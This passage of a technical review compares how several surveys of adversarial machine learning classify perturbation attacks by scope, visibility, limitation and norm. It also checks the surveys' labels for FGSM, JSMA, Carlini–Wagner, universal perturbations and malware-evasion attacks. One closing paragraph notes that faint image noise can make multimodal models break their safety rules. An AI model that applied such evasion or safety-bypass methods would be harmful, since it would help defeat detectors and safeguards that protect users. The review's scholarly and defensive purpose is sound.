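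Recent definitions for software still focus on whether the program works. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) treats the perturbation δ as a sequence of permitted actions that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. *Phantomware* (2026) starts from the set of all working variants of a program and notes that a detector might catch every one. A minimum-norm attack would then have no solution, whereas an attacker with a large enough budget can always replace a picture with a different one. Checking that a modified program still works is difficult in practice. *DroidBreaker* (2026) finds that earlier Android attacks were tested incompletely, so some of their reported successes may be apps that no longer work.

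### What carries over from images

The four dimensions carry over to different degrees:

| Dimension | Text | Sound | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same meaning | Same meaning | Same meaning, if it refers to the inserted code |
| Visibility | Separate tests for appearance, meaning and suspicion | Audibility, alone or beside the original | Plausibility to someone inspecting the program |
| Limitation | Thresholds on several measures at once | Minimum size or fixed budget, as for images | A set of permitted changes that preserve function |
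| Measurement | Edit distance, words changed, similarity | Norms in decibels, or excess over the masking threshold | No general measure of size; feature counts can mislead |

Scope needs the least adjustment for text, sound and software. Universal triggers for text already fit the definition. In software, the same inserted code can have different side effects in different programs, so δ varies even though the code is fixed, as with the toaster patch.

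## How do surveys apply the categories, and do they agree?

The main tables of Yuan and colleagues and of Machado and colleagues have eleven attacks in common. The two groups agree on what the attacker knows for all eleven, but on how to measure the perturbation for only four. Some of the differences are mistakes, and others arose because researchers gave new meanings to terms from older schemes.

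### From spam filters to perturbations

In papers from 2006 and 2010, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on machine-learning systems. They were mainly interested in systems that choose between two labels, such as virus and intrusion detectors. Yuan and colleagues summarise their three axes as follows:

- Influence: can the attacker poison the training data?
- Security violation: is the error a false positive or a false negative?
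- Specificity: does the attack aim at a particular instance or at a wide class?

None of these axes describes the size or appearance of a perturbation, but specificity comes close to scope. An attack is specific in this sense if it gets one particular email past a spam filter, rather than a wide class of emails. Yuan and colleagues use "scope" for whether an attack works on one input or many, and "specificity" for whether the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. This newer sense of specificity would have been of little use to Barreno and colleagues, because a system with two labels has only one wrong label to choose.

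The second axis, which separates false positives from false negatives, changed too. In malware detection, a false positive is a harmless program that the detector flags. A photograph classifier with 1,000 categories has no "positive" label, so Yuan and colleagues adapt the terms. They use "false negative" for a picture that people recognise but the network gets wrong, and "false positive" for a picture that people can't recognise but the network labels with confidence. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are the only work in their main table that counts as a false positive. Yuan and colleagues treat fooling images as a type of attack, while Machado and colleagues treat them as a type of perturbation and classify them under visibility. Machado and colleagues also use "security violation" for whether an attack damages a system's integrity, availability or privacy.

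Yuan and colleagues leave out influence because they consider only attackers who change the input after training. Their main addition is a group of three dimensions for the perturbation itself: scope, limitation and measurement. Machado and colleagues build on this work, that of Barreno and colleagues and several other papers, and describe their own taxonomy as broader. It adds visibility and restores influence, but drops limitation. In the same year, Silva and Najafirad keep scope, limitation and measurement. Their wording closely follows that of Yuan and colleagues, including the unusual term "constraint perturbation".

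### All four dimensions in one list

A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists scope, visibility, limitation and measurement together. It reviews what happens when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, and treats adversarial perturbations as one cause of such differences. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues credit all four dimensions to Machado and colleagues. This is wrong for limitation, which is not one of the three perturbation axes Machado and colleagues use. Yuan and colleagues had used limitation in 2017.

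The table shows where each question appears. The column for Barreno and colleagues follows the summary by Yuan and colleagues.

| Question | Barreno and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Machado and colleagues | Silva and Najafirad | Adhikarla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack affect training or use? | Influence | Use only | Influence | Timing | – |
| What does the attacker know? | – | Knowledge | Knowledge | Information | Knowledge, data availability |
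| Does the attacker choose the wrong label? | – | Specificity | Specificity | Goals | Attack goal |
| Which inputs should it work on? | Specificity | Scope | Scope | Scope | Scope |
| Do people notice it? | – | – | Visibility | – | Visibility, perceptibility |
| How does the attack keep it small? | – | Limitation | – | Limitation | Limitation |
| How large is it? | – | Measurement | Measurement | Measurement | Metrics |

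The 2023 list has nine items, but some overlap. Adhikarla and colleagues count visibility and perceptibility separately, although both concern whether anyone notices the perturbation. They also explain both "data availability" and "adversary's knowledge" by distinguishing white-box from black-box attackers.

The definition of limitation lost more of its meaning. Adhikarla and colleagues say that the goal of an optimized perturbation is to make the model misclassify the input, which is true of nearly every attack. They don't mention that the perturbation's size is minimised, so a reader who learned the term from their survey could not use it to tell L-BFGS from PGD.

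### Eleven attacks, labelled twice

Yuan and colleagues classify 18 works in their main table, and Machado and colleagues classify attacks in 33 rows. The next table shows the eleven attacks that appear in both, with Silva and Najafirad's measurements where they list the same attack. Four of these attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. JSMA, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes the most influential pixels one at a time. ZOO estimates the gradient from a model's outputs. The momentum method is an iterative form of FGSM that also uses the gradients of earlier steps. The ground-truth attack uses a verification program to find the smallest perturbation that works.

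| Attack | Limitation, Yuan and colleagues | Measurement, Yuan and colleagues | Measurement, Machado and colleagues | Measurement, Silva and Najafirad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Optimized | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| FGSM | None | Element-wise | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| BIM | None | Element-wise | ℓ∞ | – |
| Momentum method | Constraint | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | – |
| JSMA | Optimized | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | ℓ2 |
| DeepFool | Optimized | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
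| Carlini–Wagner | Optimized | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| ZOO | Optimized | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ℓp |
| Hot/Cold | Both | PASS | ℓ2 | – |
| One pixel | Constraint | ℓ0 | ℓ0 | ℓ0 |
| Ground truth | Optimized | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |

All three surveys list eight of these attacks, but they give identical measurements for only two, Carlini–Wagner and the one-pixel attack. Agreement between Yuan and colleagues and Machado and colleagues is much better on other questions:

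| Label | Same in both surveys |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | 11 of 11 |
| Scope | 10 of 11 |
| Targeted or untargeted | 9 of 11 |
| Measurement | 4 of 11 |

The surveys differ on scope only for DeepFool, which Machado and colleagues label both individual and universal. They may have been thinking of the universal algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses DeepFool at every step but has no separate row in Machado and colleagues' table.

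#### L-BFGS and JSMA

For L-BFGS, the ℓ2 label has more support than the ℓ∞ label used by Machado and colleagues, which looks like a mistake. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* writes the problem of Szegedy and colleagues as minimising the ℓ2 norm, and so do Silva and Najafirad. Yuan and colleagues leave the norm in their formula unspecified but put ℓ2 in the table. Machado and colleagues also state in a table note that L-BFGS, like FGSM, does not compute its perturbation iteratively. This is doubtful too, because L-BFGS is an iterative optimisation routine and both of the other surveys classify the attack as iterative.

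Machado and colleagues are right to classify JSMA under ℓ0. The attack stops when the label changes or when it has altered the maximum allowed number of pixels, so ℓ0 is the natural measure, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes it that way. Yuan and colleagues label it ℓ2, which fits poorly with their own text, where they report the size of the attack as the share of input features it changed. Silva and Najafirad contradict themselves more directly. They explain that JSMA differs from most attacks because it uses ℓ0, then write ℓ2 in their table. They may have taken the label from Yuan and colleagues, but the two groups could also have made the same mistake independently.

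Yuan and colleagues give the ℓ2 label again to an attack that adapts JSMA to Android malware. There it does little harm. The detector's features are either present or absent, so every change has size 1 and

‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ‖₀

When each changed feature changes by 1, changing twenty features gives an ℓ2 size of about 4.5, and changing twenty-one always gives a larger size. The ℓ2 norm therefore ranks perturbations in the same order as the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed features. In a photograph the two rankings may differ, because one large change can have a greater ℓ2 size than many small ones.

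#### FGSM and BIM

The disagreement over FGSM is mostly about wording. FGSM changes every value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, so the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε. "Element-wise" describes how the attack computes the change but doesn't measure its size, and Yuan and colleagues define only ℓp norms and PASS as measurements. BIM repeats the FGSM step and clips the result, so it also has an ℓ∞ limit. If "element-wise" counts as ℓ∞, the two surveys agree on measurement for six of the eleven attacks instead of four.

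Silva and Najafirad's extra ℓ2 label for FGSM makes sense for a variant. In the version by Miyato and colleagues, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes, the perturbation follows the gradient itself:

δ = ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

Its ℓ2 size is exactly ε. A similar explanation works for DeepFool. Its basic version minimises ℓ2, but Yuan and colleagues mention that the method extends to other norms, so DeepFool's label depends on whether a survey covers only the basic version.

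#### Hot/Cold and the ground-truth attack

Neither label for Hot/Cold is quite right. PASS is used only in the acceptance test, which checks whether a finished image counts as adversarial. The search looks for the shortest step in one fixed direction, and that step has the smallest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size, so the search doesn't justify singling out ℓ2. A table would need separate entries for the search and the acceptance test.

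Only Silva and Najafirad choose ℓ0 for the ground-truth attack. Yuan and colleagues give ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in both their text and their table, and Machado and colleagues agree. The search that Silva and Najafirad describe keeps reducing ε until the verification program finds no more adversarial inputs, and it could use any of these norms, not just ℓ0.

### Limitation labels and the formulas behind them

Of the three surveys, only Yuan and colleagues' has a table that labels attacks by limitation. The table lists ten works under "optimized", five under "constraint" and four under "none", with Hot/Cold under both "optimized" and "constraint". Several of these labels conflict with formulas in the same survey.

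Yuan and colleagues classify four works under "none", but three of them have an explicit budget: the papers that introduced FGSM, BIM and a targeted, single-step version of FGSM. The momentum method takes the same kind of sign step, yet the survey classifies it under "constraint".

Yuan and colleagues label the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues "optimized", although the formula requires only ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. They probably chose this label because the algorithm calls DeepFool, which minimises each individual step. Conversely, they label an attack by Liu and colleagues that targets several networks at once "constraint", although the formula adds λ‖x' − x‖ to the loss and minimises the total, much as L-BFGS does.

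Relabelling these five works according to the printed formulas keeps the minimum-norm count at ten, raises the fixed-budget count from five to eight, and lowers the "none" count from four to one. The work still under "none" is the one on fooling images, which have no original to measure a distance from. Minimum-norm attacks are still slightly more common, but the original table makes fixed-budget attacks look much rarer than they were.

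The measurement labels have a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues list ℓ2 for Sabour and colleagues' attack on a network's internal representations, although their formula sets an ℓ∞ limit on the change to the image. The label may refer to the distance between representations, which the attack minimises, rather than the size of the perturbation.

Silva and Najafirad define limitation but hardly use it. Their table has columns for the norm, the number of steps and the field of application, but none for scope or limitation. They say that the Carlini–Wagner attack solves the same problem as FGSM, finding a minimal perturbation that changes the prediction, but their own formula for FGSM maximises the loss within a budget. The distinction between optimized and constraint perturbations could have prevented this confusion.

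### How often each category occurs

The following counts come from the main table of Yuan and colleagues, which covers papers from before November 2017, and from the September 2020 version of the survey by Machado and colleagues. An attack can have several labels, so some counts add up to more than the number of entries:

| Dimension | Yuan and colleagues, 18 works | Machado and colleagues, 33 rows |
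|---|---|---|
| Scope | 16 individual, 1 universal, 1 without a label | 31 individual, 4 universal |
| Visibility | – | 30 optimal, 3 visible, 1 physical |
| Limitation | 10 optimized, 5 constraint, 4 none | – |
| Measurement | 11 ℓ2, 5 ℓ∞, 3 element-wise, 4 others | 18 ℓ2, 17 ℓ∞, 2 custom; the rest ℓ0 or ℓ1 |

The ℓ∞ norm seems to have caught up with ℓ2 between the two surveys, but this is partly an effect of labelling. Counting the three element-wise entries as ℓ∞ gives ℓ2 a lead of eleven to eight in the earlier survey, and correcting the entry for L-BFGS would give it a lead of nineteen to sixteen in the later one. The surveys also list different attacks, so they are weak evidence for a trend in the field.

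#### Scope

Universal attacks are rare in both of Yuan and colleagues' tables. The main table lists one. The second table, which covers applications such as face recognition, reading comprehension and malware, lists two more: an attack on a model that labels every pixel in a street scene, and the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues.

The frames are hard to classify. Yuan and colleagues compare them to universal perturbations because the attacker optimises them over a set of face images, but each pair was made for one attacker's face. Machado and colleagues label the stop-sign stickers and the method behind the 3D-printed turtle "individual", although both also have to work in many pictures of a single object. A perturbation for many views of one object can be universal in one survey and individual in another because neither scheme has a category in between.

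#### Visibility

Thirty of the 33 rows in the table of Machado and colleagues are labelled "optimal", so this dimension barely separates the attacks. No row is labelled "indistinguishable", "fooling image" or "noise". The definitions exclude two of these from a list of successful attack algorithms, because indistinguishable perturbations don't fool the model and noise is either harmless in intent or not optimised. Fooling images could have had a row, since Machado and colleagues cite the work of Nguyen and colleagues when they define the category, and Yuan and colleagues include it in their table.

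The table lists FGSM as both "optimal" and "visible". No single image can be both, because optimal perturbations are imperceptible by definition. The two labels make sense only if they describe perturbations made with different budgets, such as the faint pattern on the panda and the much stronger one on handwritten digits. But then most of the other attacks need both labels too, since nearly any attack becomes visible if its budget is large enough. Machado and colleagues note that a higher confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack usually produces perturbations that people can easily see, yet they label that attack only "optimal".

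The one-pixel attack, by contrast, is listed as "visible", although many participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues missed a large change to one colour value of a single pixel. Visibility depends on the image and the perturbation budget at least as much as on the algorithm.

#### Limitation and measurement outside image classification

The second table of Yuan and colleagues applies the perturbation dimensions to other tasks. All 16 entries have a scope, but only five have a limitation and seven a measurement, with "N/A" for the rest. All five limitations are "optimized".

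Some of the gaps are easy to understand. One attack on reading-comprehension models adds a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph, and no ℓp norm measures the size of that change. Others could have been filled, since Yuan and colleagues do give a measurement for a text-classifier attack that removes as few words as possible. They use ℓ0, which here counts the removed words.

Scope is the easiest dimension to apply, and the surveys agree on it almost completely, but they put nearly every attack in the same category. Measurement separates the attacks better, but most of the surveys' disagreements are about it.

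### Surveys organised by other questions

The layout of a table also affects what a reader can find in it. Yuan and colleagues list the categories with reference numbers beside each one. This makes it easy to find, say, every attack that uses ℓ∞, but checking a single attack means searching every row for its number. Omissions are also easy to miss, such as the missing scope label for the paper behind the targeted version of FGSM. Machado and colleagues give each attack its own row, where a missing label would leave an empty cell.

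Silva and Najafirad mainly review defences, and describe attacks because adversarial training needs them. They separate white-box, black-box and physical-world attacks. Their table shows whether an attack takes one step or many, which matters because adversarial training runs the attack repeatedly. The table doesn't identify universal attacks, so readers have to find them in the descriptions.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes attacks mostly in order of publication rather than grouping them by properties of the perturbation. It also separates attacks tested under laboratory conditions from those tested in real-world conditions. This separation helps readers find out whether an attack has worked on printed or solid objects. The survey also covers scope. Its introduction contrasts image-specific perturbations with universal ones, and a column in a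 summary table marks attacks as specific or universal.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for NIST sorts attacks first by the stage of learning and the attacker, not by the perturbation. Someone responsible for a deployed model can use it to see which attacks are possible given what an outsider could know and change. The taxonomy classes attacks on a finished model as evasion, and universal attacks as a subtype of white-box evasion.

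Universal attacks don't fit well under white-box evasion, because an attack's scope is independent of what the attacker knows about the model. Machado and colleagues, for example, list UPSET as both universal and black-box. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed on one network often fooled others. A reader who saw universal attacks listed only under white-box evasion might conclude that keeping a model's parameters secret prevents them.

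Jain and colleagues organise their 2026 survey of multimodal models by the attacker's objective. A developer worried about a particular outcome can look it up without first knowing which norm or search method an attack uses. But one method can serve several objectives. Faint noise, for example, might make a model misdescribe a picture or break its safety rules, depending on the output the attacker optimises for. To compare perturbations, a reader would have to collect them from different parts of the survey and check that their budgets use the same norm and pixel scale.
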